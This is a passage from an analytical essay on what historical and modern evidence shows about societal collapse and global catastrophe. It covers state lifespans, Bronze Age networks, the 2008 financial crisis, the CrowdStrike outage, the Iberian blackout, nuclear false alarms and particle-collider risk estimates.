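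Wand assumes that states have a constant risk of ending, and that the chance of a state appearing in a database rises with its lifespan. In an invented example, states last 150 years on average, and researchers record a state that lasted *t* years with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/100). They therefore record 18 per cent of the states that lasted 20 years and 95 per cent of those that lasted 300. In the resulting database, the risk appears to start at zero, climb and then level off, although the true risk is constant. When Wand fitted this kind of model to the real data, it matched MOROS almost exactly as well as the ageing model did, and Seshat slightly less well. He does not claim to have refuted the ageing theory, but the data give little basis for choosing between the two.

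Even if states do age, the ones in these databases usually ended while others around them carried on. There is no reason to expect a worldwide network of states to follow the same curve as a single state. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones, which is a reasonable warning about individual countries.

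### Population losses and recoveries

The end date of a state does not show how many people lived through its fall. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied population directly, using radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years. More people leave more hearths, bones and rubbish, so the number of dated remains gives a rough index of population. For each region, the team fitted a curve of steady growth and simulated the dates that such growth would produce. They called a period a downturn if the real index fell below the range containing 90 per cent of the simulations. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

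They scored each downturn on how far the population fell and how well it recovered. If the index was *b* at the start, *x* at its lowest and *e* at the end, then:

- resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)
- resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

For example, if the index falls from 100 to 60 and returns to 90, resistance is about 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Resistance is 1 if the index does not fall, and resilience is 1 if it recovers fully. The median resilience was 0.64, equivalent to regaining nearly four fifths of what was lost.

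Populations that had downturns more often tended to lose less (resistance) and recover better (resilience). The frequency of downturns accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned from each downturn, passed on useful practices and built stronger ties with their neighbours.

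However, the link between the frequency of downturns and resistance is harder to interpret because of how the study measured frequency. It divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length, so a region's third downturn scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500. A short downturn therefore counts as frequent even if the previous one was long ago. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so at least part of the link may come from the formula.

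If people did learn from repeated downturns, that is encouraging about droughts and crop failures, which most farming societies face many times. It is much less encouraging about a failure of the whole worldwide system, because there has never been one to learn from. The recoveries were also slow. A population counts as resilient even if it took a century to recover, which is longer than the lifetime of anyone who saw the decline begin.

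### Similar shocks with different outcomes

Hoyer and colleagues began by observing that the same climate can coincide with disaster in one country and little trouble in another. England and France both had political upheavals during the cold of the mid-seventeenth century. But between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was milder, France had a series of revolutions and England had none.

Some researchers attribute much of the difference in how societies withstand similar shocks to three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a government that is losing money and public trust. Their best example is China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). In the eighteenth century, officials used state granaries to relieve famine, and natural disasters caused little unrest. By the nineteenth century, each farmer had less land,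 corruption had ruined the granaries, and the civil service examinations had left many candidates frustrated. Similar droughts and famines were now followed by great violence. One failed candidate led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, among the bloodiest civil wars in history.

This is better evidence than a comparison between two countries, because the state and the kind of shock stayed roughly the same while the state's vulnerability grew. It is still imperfect, because Britain and other foreign powers were putting pressure on China at the same time, and Hoyer and colleagues chose their cases knowing how each had turned out.

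A larger sample gives less support for predicting outcomes. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compared 168 crises from prehistoric to industrial times and found that their consequences, such as civil wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms, did not correlate with one another. It concluded that there is no typical crisis. In an earlier draft of the study, summarised by FJehn (2024) in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, about half the crises involved civil war and only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) compares the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with its narrow stem and wide blade, because societies enter crises under similar pressures but leave them in many different ways. If so, history may help people notice that a country is becoming fragile, but it is much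 less useful for predicting what will happen next.

### The Late Bronze Age

Most of these studies treat each society as a separate case. The states around the eastern Mediterranean in the Late Bronze Age, from about 1700 to 1200 BCE, are a closer parallel to today's world because they depended on one another and several fell at about the same time.

Bronze is about nine parts copper to one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia, so few states could make bronze from their own supplies. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) cites at least 175 exchanges between 28 states and cities that archaeologists have documented in texts or inferred from remains. These include royal marriages, military aid, and cargoes of metal, grain and pottery. Most of the evidence comes from palaces and cities, and much less is known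 about how far villages relied on this trade.

Soon after 1200 BCE, the Mycenaean palaces and the Hittite Empire fell, and attackers destroyed Ugarit, a rich trading city on the Syrian coast. The region had become drier, and letters from the time describe famine. Earthquakes and invaders whom historians call the Sea Peoples also struck the region, and there may have been rebellions. Many researchers now think it took several of these shocks together to cause the collapse, since the same societies had survived earlier wars and disasters.

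Linkov and colleagues modelled the region as a network of ten places joined by political and trade links. A place failed if it had fewer than two political links to working partners, or if it lost more than two thirds of its trade links. They removed places from the network and tracked the resulting failures until no more occurred.

Removing a single place never caused more than one further failure. Removing two caused no further damage for 27 of the 45 possible pairs, and only a little for another 15. Removing Egypt and Ugarit left just three places standing, and removing the Hittites with either Egypt or Ugarit destroyed the whole network. Linkov and colleagues dismiss the pair of Egypt and the Hittites because Egypt did not in fact collapse. They consider the loss of Ugarit and the Hittites a plausible start to the real cascade.

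But that cascade also ends with the fall of Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, so Egypt's survival counts against both the scenario Linkov and colleagues prefer and the one they reject. The result also depends on the model's rules. Linkov and colleagues required two political links because requiring one made the network too robust, while requiring three made it collapse without any shock. The model therefore shows only that a cascade was possible under suitable rules.

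It is still unclear whether trade spread the collapse. Drought could have ruined harvests across the region even if the states had never traded. If trade spread the collapse, states should have fallen in an order that matches their trade links, and if drought was the main cause, the driest and least prepared places should have fallen first. The dates are too imprecise to tell. Ugarit probably fell around 1185 BCE and Troy around 1180, but both dates are estimates. For the city of Megiddo, archaeologists have proposed dates from 1177 to 1130 or later.

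Trade connections did not ruin everyone who had them. The Phoenicians, who lived on the coast south of Ugarit, came through the crisis and later spread an alphabet that was easier to learn than the old scripts. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) discusses what the network model implies for today's global systems. The model's most useful lesson, which does not depend on what happened in the Bronze Age, is that a network may survive the loss of any one member and still fail when it loses two. People who had seen only single failures would have had no warning of this.

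### Kemp's argument about who suffers

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people in the past but would be terrible for them now. He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths". They arose where rulers could seize and store grain, control the best weapons and stop people from moving away. Kemp argues that these societies became fragile as the elite took more, and that when they fell, their subjects escaped taxes and forced labour. He cites evidence that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of the western Roman Empire.

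He thinks a modern collapse would be worse because rulers fighting to keep power might use nuclear weapons and most people could no longer return to farming or foraging. The dangers are also greater. The climate shifts that accompanied past collapses were usually regional and about 1 °C, but the whole world may now warm by around 3 °C.

The claim about the past is more doubtful. Taller skeletons may only show that the survivors had more land each because so many others had died. The Black Death raised wages for some European workers, but it killed many of the people who caught it. Kemp's database cannot show how often collapse helped people, because it does not yet record what happened to them when a state ended. SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, by members of the Seshat project, reports that the vast majority of more than 150 past crises led to huge loss of life, civil war,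 the failure of critical institutions or complete collapse. The sample covers crises in general, so it does not refute Kemp, but it suggests that gentle collapses were unusual. Collapse may often have harmed the people who lived through it and helped their grandchildren.

Other researchers consider inequality only part of the explanation for collapse. Hoyer and colleagues agree that it weakens states, but found that outcomes varied widely even among societies under similar pressures. However, Kemp's claim that a modern collapse would be worse than ancient ones does not depend on his account of the past. Someone who thinks every ancient collapse was a disaster can still accept it.

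### What carries over to the present

The most obvious difference is scale, which raises the risk because a worldwide collapse might leave no unaffected neighbours. The people of Monte Albán could move to other towns, and people in the eastern Mediterranean still had neighbours with working governments. But the extent of the damage would depend on the cause, and even within the Bronze Age network some places fared much better than others.

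Most people in ancient states grew food, so they could still eat if their government collapsed. Today more than half of humanity lives in towns, and many farmers buy their seed, fuel and fertiliser. Without those supplies, the land could not feed eight billion people. This dependence greatly increases the number of people who might die in a collapse, but it increases the risk of extinction less, as long as many people still live by subsistence farming.

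Modern weapons also raise the risk. Bronze Age armies could burn a city, but they could not block sunlight over a continent or poison land far from the fighting. A modern government that lost control of its territory might also lose control of its nuclear weapons. Past collapses help little in judging how likely that is, because no state that collapsed before the twentieth century had comparable weapons.

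Stored knowledge would probably make recovery easier now than it was in the past. When the Mycenaean palaces fell, the Greeks lost their writing system, which only a few scribes had used. Billions of people can now read, and libraries in every country hold books on medicine, farming and engineering. But digital records cannot be read without electricity, and making transformers takes a factory and workers who know how to run it, as well as a book. No past collapse can show how quickly people would rebuild industry, because no industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide.

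The ability to respond has improved the most. Modern governments can forecast storms, identify a new virus and ship grain to another continent, while a Hittite king may not have known that the harvest had failed elsewhere. This lowers the risk from many shocks, but the response often relies on ports, power lines and payment systems that the shock may damage. It also relies on officials continuing to do their jobs. The Qing granaries relieved famines for generations before corruption ruined them, so a government that coped with the last disaster may still fail in the next.

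## What shocks to today's global systems can show

In the last two decades, parts of the world's payment networks and power grids have failed while investigators kept records, sometimes down to the second. Bronze Age kingdoms had no such systems. These recent failures are the most direct evidence there is about how today's global systems could collapse, because a worldwide collapse would involve the same banks, cables and software. The main weakness of this evidence is that all of these failures stopped. It is as important to study what stopped them as what started them, because whatever stopped them might be missing in a larger failure.

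### The financial crisis of 2008

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's loss can become another's. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and debts of 95. It can lose 5 and still pay everyone. If 8 of its assets are a loan to another bank that goes bankrupt and repays nothing, the first bank fails too, and its own lenders then lose money.

Before 2008, American lenders bundled mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe how this distanced investors from the houses that backed their investments, so they were less able to judge the risk and had less reason to try. Rating agencies gave their highest grade to securities of very poor quality. When borrowers began to default, banks could not write off the bad debts as fast as those debts accumulated.

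After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, nobody knew what many securities were worth, so nobody could tell which of the firms holding them were solvent. Banks and companies stopped dealing with one another. World trade collapsed, the economies of every major region began to shrink at once, and the price of oil fell by nearly 100 dollars a barrel in three months. Much of this damage came from doubt as well as unpaid debts, because a sound bank could lose its funding if its lenders could not check that it was sound.

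Homer-Dixon and colleagues credit the largest coordinated central-bank intervention in history with halting the crisis. Central banks supplied trillions of dollars, and governments took over hundreds of failing banks and businesses. They could do so because central banks create money and investors still trusted large governments to repay what they borrowed.

When Iceland's three main banks failed in October 2008, the state could not save them. They had grown to about ten times the country's annual output, and much of their debt was in foreign currencies. The International Monetary Fund and neighbouring countries lent Iceland money. If a crisis destroyed trust in the debts of the largest governments, no lender would be big enough to do the same for them. The events of 2008 are therefore good evidence of how a financial failure spreads, but they provide little evidence about what would happen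 if it reached the governments that normally step in.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank cannot repay all its depositors on the same day, because it has lent or invested most of their money. Silicon Valley Bank, in California, mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. It had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

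On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost 1.8 billion dollars on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew about 42 billion dollars, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another 100 billion the following morning, but regulators closed it before they could. In 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, took about ten days to withdraw 17 billion.

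*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter contributed to the speed of the run. It measured each bank's exposure by how much people had tweeted about the bank before the run. Banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks did. An earlier draft put the difference at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis. Exposed banks that also had the usual weaknesses suffered larger withdrawals. From hour to hour, heavy attention on Twitter predicted further falls in a bank's share price, but the falls were no larger when the tweets were negative.

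Attention plausibly matters in a bank run because depositors may withdraw just because they think others might. But people also tweet about banks that are already in trouble, and the same news could have caused both the tweets and the losses. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* reports that industry observers agree social media made the runs worse but disagree about how much. It also lists rising interest rates, poor management and slow supervisors among the causes.

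Marco Cipriani and other economists later used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that had suffered runs that month, only two of which failed. Large depositors seem to have driven the runs, and they can hear bad news by telephone, without Twitter. The case is therefore stronger evidence about fast information and online withdrawals than about Twitter.

On Sunday 12 March the American government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had just failed. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, also offered to lend to banks against the full face value of their bonds. These measures removed most of the reason for depositors to run, although another large bank, First Republic, failed in May. Officials had a weekend to prepare the measures while the banks were shut, and they would have had much less time if the run had started on a Monday.

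### The CrowdStrike failure

A fault in a shared component can harm all its users at once, whereas debts and rumours spread harm from one victim to the next. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a February 2024 version of the software, which included a new template for detecting attacks. The template defined 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every set of rules that used the template accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July the company sent out new rules that required a particular value for that input. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end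 of its list in memory and crashed the computer.

The faulty code had passed several layers of tests, but those tests accepted anything in the twenty-first field, and the program that checked new rules assumed the software would receive all 21 inputs. Because the checks all missed the same fault, passing several of them gave little more assurance than passing one. CrowdStrike had also released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers, a step it now takes.

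The CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). Microsoft said the disruption was so wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services (GeekWire, *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). Researchers estimated that the outage disrupted services at at least 759 American hospitals, and over a fifth of the outages they observed affected services for patients (Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*). They probed hospital systems over the internet, so they could detect an outage but not whether it harmed anyone.

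CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but many machines could not receive the correction because they crashed each time they started. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file, often one computer at a time. By 29 July, the number of online Windows computers with the software was back to about 99 per cent of its level before the update. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file, so they kept working.

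The technicians also had electricity, telephones and undamaged data, which an attacker might not have left them. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya scrambled the data on computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt its network from one surviving copy of a crucial directory, on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had by chance taken offline before the attack. Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure is reassuring about similar accidents, but much less so about an attack on the same software.

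### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was a true cascade. Equipment on a power grid disconnects itself to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Shortly after 12.30, the voltage rose in southern Spain and some generators disconnected. Losing them pushed the voltage up further, so more generators disconnected. Less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. European investigators described it as the first blackout on the continent known to have been caused by a cascade of rising voltage.

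Much of the equipment worked as designed. Like the banks that stopped lending in 2008, each generator protected itself in a way that made things worse for the others.

Automatic protection also quickly cut the lines to France and Morocco, which kept the failure from spreading. Operators then reconnected those lines and restarted the grid with power from both countries and from hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. Nearly everyone had electricity by the next morning. If France had lost power too, Spain would have had to rely on its own plants, and the restart would probably have taken longer.

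### Food trade as a buffer and a channel

Food trade is a good test of whether connection protects or endangers people, because it has done both. Suppose ten countries of equal size have harvests that typically vary by 10 per cent from year to year. If the variations are independent, the combined harvest typically varies by only about 3 per cent, so countries that trade can cover each other's bad years. If all ten harvests rise and fall together, the combined harvest also varies by 10 per cent, and trade cannot reduce the variation.

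Good historical evidence supports the protective effect. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared districts of colonial India before and after the railway arrived. Poor rains were far less likely to bring famine once a district had a railway, because grain could come from elsewhere.

The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, as bad weather, expensive oil and the use of crops for fuel pushed it up. Brazil, India, Vietnam and others banned some food exports to protect their own people, which drove prices higher still. Homer-Dixon and colleagues point out that many importing countries had run down their grain stores because they trusted the world market. Tens of millions of people suffered, and food riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

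The price of rice roughly tripled in a few months, although the world's rice harvest had not fallen. Governments changed their trade restrictions to protect their own countries from rising food prices, which pushed world prices up further. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that these changes accounted for about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices.

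Rice prices began to fall after Japan signalled that it would release rice from its stockpiles. High prices also encouraged farmers, and the main wheat and maize exporters produced 25 to 30 per cent more the following year. But Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after a drought, and by the spring of 2011 food prices averaged 20 per cent above their 2008 level.

About twenty governments restricted food exports when COVID-19 spread in 2020, but the repeat of the 2008 food price crisis that many people feared did not happen. Shawn Arita and other economists estimated that the pandemic reduced agricultural trade that year by 5 to 10 per cent, and other trade by two to three times as much. Grain stores were much fuller than in 2008, which probably helped, but they were not the only reason, because the restrictions were also narrower and mostly ended within months.

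Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted a concentrated supply of wheat, since the two countries had provided more than a quarter of the world's exports. Wheat prices rose by over half within about two weeks. They fell back to near their pre-war level by late summer, after other exporters sold more and an agreement reopened Ukrainian ports. The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) warns that food production relies on a few species, specialised countries and long trade routes. The report plausibly lists this reliance as a source of vulnerability, but doesn't measure how much risk it adds.

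These cases suggest that trade protects well against a local harvest failure, and that export bans do the most harm when stores are low. None of them involved a large fall in the global harvest. After an eruption that dimmed the sun everywhere, few countries would have a surplus to share, and governments would have a far stronger reason to keep what they had.

### General accounts of linked crises

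Helbing's 2013 paper *Globally networked risks and how to respond* argues that many disasters result from the way a system's parts interact, so looking for a bad part or an outside shock misses the cause. Its simplest example is a crowd. Above a certain density, people's bodies press together so tightly that small accidental pushes add up to waves of pressure that knock people over, and some can die even if nobody behaves badly.

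He sees the same pattern in finance. When Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had foreseen the 2008 crisis, the British Academy replied that people had mostly done their own jobs well by the usual standards, but had missed how the imbalances added up. A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its investments, but if every bank does this, they all become exposed to each other.

Helbing recommends backups that work on different principles from the main system, and deliberate weak points, like fuses, that break before the damage spreads. The recent cases support both ideas. Linux computers kept working in 2024 because they did not share the faulty file, and in 2025 the line to France acted much like a fuse.

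Homer-Dixon and colleagues go further with what they call synchronous failure. In their account, the slow build-up behind a "long fuse big bang" can happen in several systems at once. Links between the systems then bring them to crisis at about the same time, and the combined crisis spreads through global networks. They think oil connected the financial and food crises of 2008. High petrol prices made it harder for people with long commutes to pay their mortgages and also made food more expensive to grow.

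In several American cities, house prices fell less near the centre than in distant suburbs, which is some evidence for the link with mortgages. But petrol reached four dollars a gallon only in June 2008, when house prices had been falling for well over a year and the investment bank Bear Stearns had already needed a rescue. Expensive petrol may have made the crisis worse, but it could not have started the fall in house prices. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis.

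Since then, many writers have adopted the word "polycrisis" for crises in several systems that become causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a similar change in the study of existential risk, from tracing chains that start with a single hazard to studying the properties of networks. The economic historian Tooze (2025), in *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, accepts that people have avoided several great depressions and a nuclear war, but likens this to a foot race with no rest. He argues that crisis-fighting rarely addresses the underlying trends, so tension keeps building even when people cope well.

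It is hard to say what evidence would count against these accounts. If a crisis counts as evidence that tension was high, and a successful response counts as evidence that tension is still rising, then every outcome fits. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that reliable, independent measures of stress and of a system's capacity to cope would avoid this problem. Nobody has such measures for the world economy, so people usually infer from a crisis that stress exceeded capacity.

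Another test is to look for cases where the supposed causes were present but no great crisis followed. In 2022, war coincided with expensive energy, expensive food and fast-rising interest rates, and the world economy slowed but did not collapse. One such case does not refute a theory that these causes make a crisis more likely, but many would weaken it, and researchers can find them only if they also study periods without crises.

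Homer-Dixon and colleagues also suggest listing the crises of the last century to see whether the pattern is changing. Related counts across 175 countries show that different types of recorded shock, such as floods, currency crises and armed conflicts, occurred in the same country and year increasingly often from 1970 to 2000. The increase then stopped, and in most regions reversed, although the world went on becoming more connected. Better reporting may explain part of the earlier rise. The counts also give small and large shocks equal weight and cannot show whether one caused another, so they are evidence against a steady worldwide increase in coinciding shocks, but not against a growing danger from the largest ones.

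*Global Governance Dimensions of Globally Networked Risks* makes the different criticism that this research relies on naive assumptions about how governments and others behave. The cases here give this criticism some support. The network of ships and ports was much the same in 2008 and 2020, and the main differences were how full the stores were and what governments chose to do.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues answer the charge of pessimism by describing a race between growing problems and a growing ability to solve them, without claiming to know which will win. Their uncertainty seems fair on the present evidence. These accounts can help show where to look for hidden links, but they do not yet support an estimate of how likely a worldwide collapse is.

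### From small failures to large ones

Small failures are common enough to count, and statisticians try to estimate the frequency of very large ones by fitting a curve to the sizes of past events. For human height, the curve drops so fast that nobody is ten times as tall as the average. A heavy-tailed distribution drops much more slowly, so extremely large events are rare but not negligible. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is (*x*/*m*)^(−*a*), where *m* is the smallest size counted and *a* is a constant.

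Suppose a record contains 100 blackouts that each cut power to at least 100,000 people, and that *a* is 1. Blackouts ten times as large are then ten times as rare.

| People cut off | Blackouts expected in a record of this length |
|---|---|
| At least 100,000 | 100 |
| At least 1 million | 10 |
| At least 10 million | 1 |
| At least 100 million | 0.1 |
| At least 1 billion | 0.01 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and they depend heavily on *a*. If *a* were 1.2, a blackout affecting a billion people would be about six times rarer than in the table, and it is hard to distinguish 1.2 from 1 with a record of only 100 events.

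Averages can mislead as well. Helbing notes that if *a* is between 1 and 2, the distribution has no finite standard deviation, and if *a* is below 1, it has no finite average either. In practice, the average recorded loss keeps jumping upwards as larger events occur. Real losses have a ceiling, since no blackout can affect more people than the world's population, so a true average exists, but the average over a quiet period may be far below it.

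A more serious problem is that large events may have different causes from small ones. Most blackouts start with something like a storm or a faulty switch and spread along wires, so they stop where the grid ends. This suggests that, among the largest blackouts, frequency should fall faster with size than it does in the table. However, an extreme solar storm could damage several unconnected grids at once, and records of ordinary blackouts can't show how often that would happen.

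The way a failure is stopped may also change with its size. When a small American bank fails, regulators usually find a healthy bank to buy it. If most banks failed together, there would be few buyers left. Helbing argues that a growing cascade can use up the resources needed for recovery, so it becomes more likely to grow further as it gets larger. He illustrates this with a computer model of an epidemic, and concludes that stopping a cascade early is worth great effort, even when the damage still looks minor.

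Extrapolating from small failures can also overstate the risk of large ones, because a large failure attracts a larger response. Governments often let small firms go bankrupt, but in 2008 they spent enormous sums to prevent a general collapse. Extrapolation is reasonable as long as the same causes and remedies operate at both scales. Anyone who uses it to estimate the risk of a worldwide collapse needs evidence of this beyond the fitted curve.

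### Nuclear near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but did not. Homer-Dixon and colleagues count an event as a crisis only if it causes actual harm, which excludes near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This makes crises easier to identify, but it leaves out some of the most relevant evidence about the worst outcomes.

The best-known near misses involve false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high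 clouds for missile launches.

Some researchers think such cases show how close the world has come to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that safety measures could themselves create danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota saw what was probably a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for an intruder and raised the alarm for sabotage. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

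The defence analyst Bruno Tertrais draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that many of the stories have been exaggerated in retelling, and that safeguards repeatedly worked and the people in charge did their jobs. Petrov's superiors, for example, might well have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine.

Counting false alarms cannot settle how large the risk of war is. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms in 80 years and none led to war. If each had a 21 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 10 per cent, the threshold used earlier for the survival record. The limit is therefore about 21 per cent for each alarm. At one alarm every eight years, that allows an annual risk of up to about 1 in 39, only slightly below the limit of 1 in 35 from 80 years without a war. A longer list of alarms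 would not help much, because it would lower the limit for each alarm but raise the number of alarms by about the same proportion.

Near misses are more informative when investigators examine what stopped them. If a false warning must get past three independent checks, and each check misses one in ten, only one warning in a thousand gets through. If the checks share a weakness, as CrowdStrike's tests did, nearly one in ten could get through. The satellites and radars that officers consulted in 1979 were separate from the faulty display, so they were a real second check, which supports Tertrais in that case. The wiring in Wisconsin supports Sagan, because the alarm itself created the danger and only a hurried improvisation stopped the aircraft.

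The people who interpret a warning may also be prone to the same error, because they all know whether their countries are close to war. Officers who think an attack is unlikely will look for a fault in the equipment. During a severe crisis, the same officers might believe the same warning, and each might take the others' alarm as confirmation. False alarms in calm periods are therefore only partly comparable to a false alarm in a crisis. Records from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 are more relevant, but that crisis lasted only thirteen days.

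## What calculations and simulations can show

Some dangers have never produced even a near miss. Researchers can still try to calculate what would happen from laws and components tested elsewhere, as astronomers did when they predicted Neptune. The method works best for systems with few, well-understood parts and is less reliable for burning cities, harvests and trade.

### Igniting the atmosphere

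At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might then heat the neighbouring air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this very unlikely. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that scientists could not call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report the following year.

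Konopinski and colleagues compared the energy that a very hot region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. At such temperatures, air is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the region gains more energy than it loses. The researchers called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the region will cool however hot it starts.

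Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful plausible reaction. Even so, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, was lowest at about 100 billion degrees, where it was 1.6.

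That is a narrow margin, but a bomb heats the air only to a few million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air, more than 100 metres across, to the dangerous temperature would have taken the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of fuel, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Later evidence supported the calculation. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

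Konopinski and colleagues nevertheless admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) contrasts this with a story about Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Compton reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the risk of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for any such figure. When he asked about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up.

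A safety factor of 1.6 means that the reaction could spread only if the calculation was wrong by more than that factor or had left something out. The factor does not correspond to any particular probability of disaster, so anyone who wants a probability has to judge how likely such a mistake is.

### Particle colliders

In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began colliding gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of particle that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were possible, lasted long enough and carried a negative charge, one might absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt this, but their theories concerned a kind of matter that nobody had observed.

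Reviewers therefore looked for a natural analogue. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. But when a cosmic ray hits something at rest, the debris keeps moving fast, whereas two beams that collide head-on can leave debris that hardly moves. Slow strangelets would be more likely to interact with the matter around them, so the Moon's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it first seems.

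Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz reviewed the question for the European laboratory CERN. They tried to avoid this difficulty by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets that formed, and new stars would eventually absorb them and be destroyed. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common. The three physicists calculated that the chance of the Brookhaven collider destroying the Earth in its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. A separate group of reviewers used the survival of the Moon and got limits from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions about strangelets.

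Dar and his colleagues called their upper limit on the risk "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that this small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Dar and his colleagues also wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that time a risk at their limit would add up to about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

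Kent also compared the limit with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group of people below about one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole population would require a yearly risk far below one in a million billion. He thinks counting future generations would justify a much stricter limit. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the general rule that the worse an outcome is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

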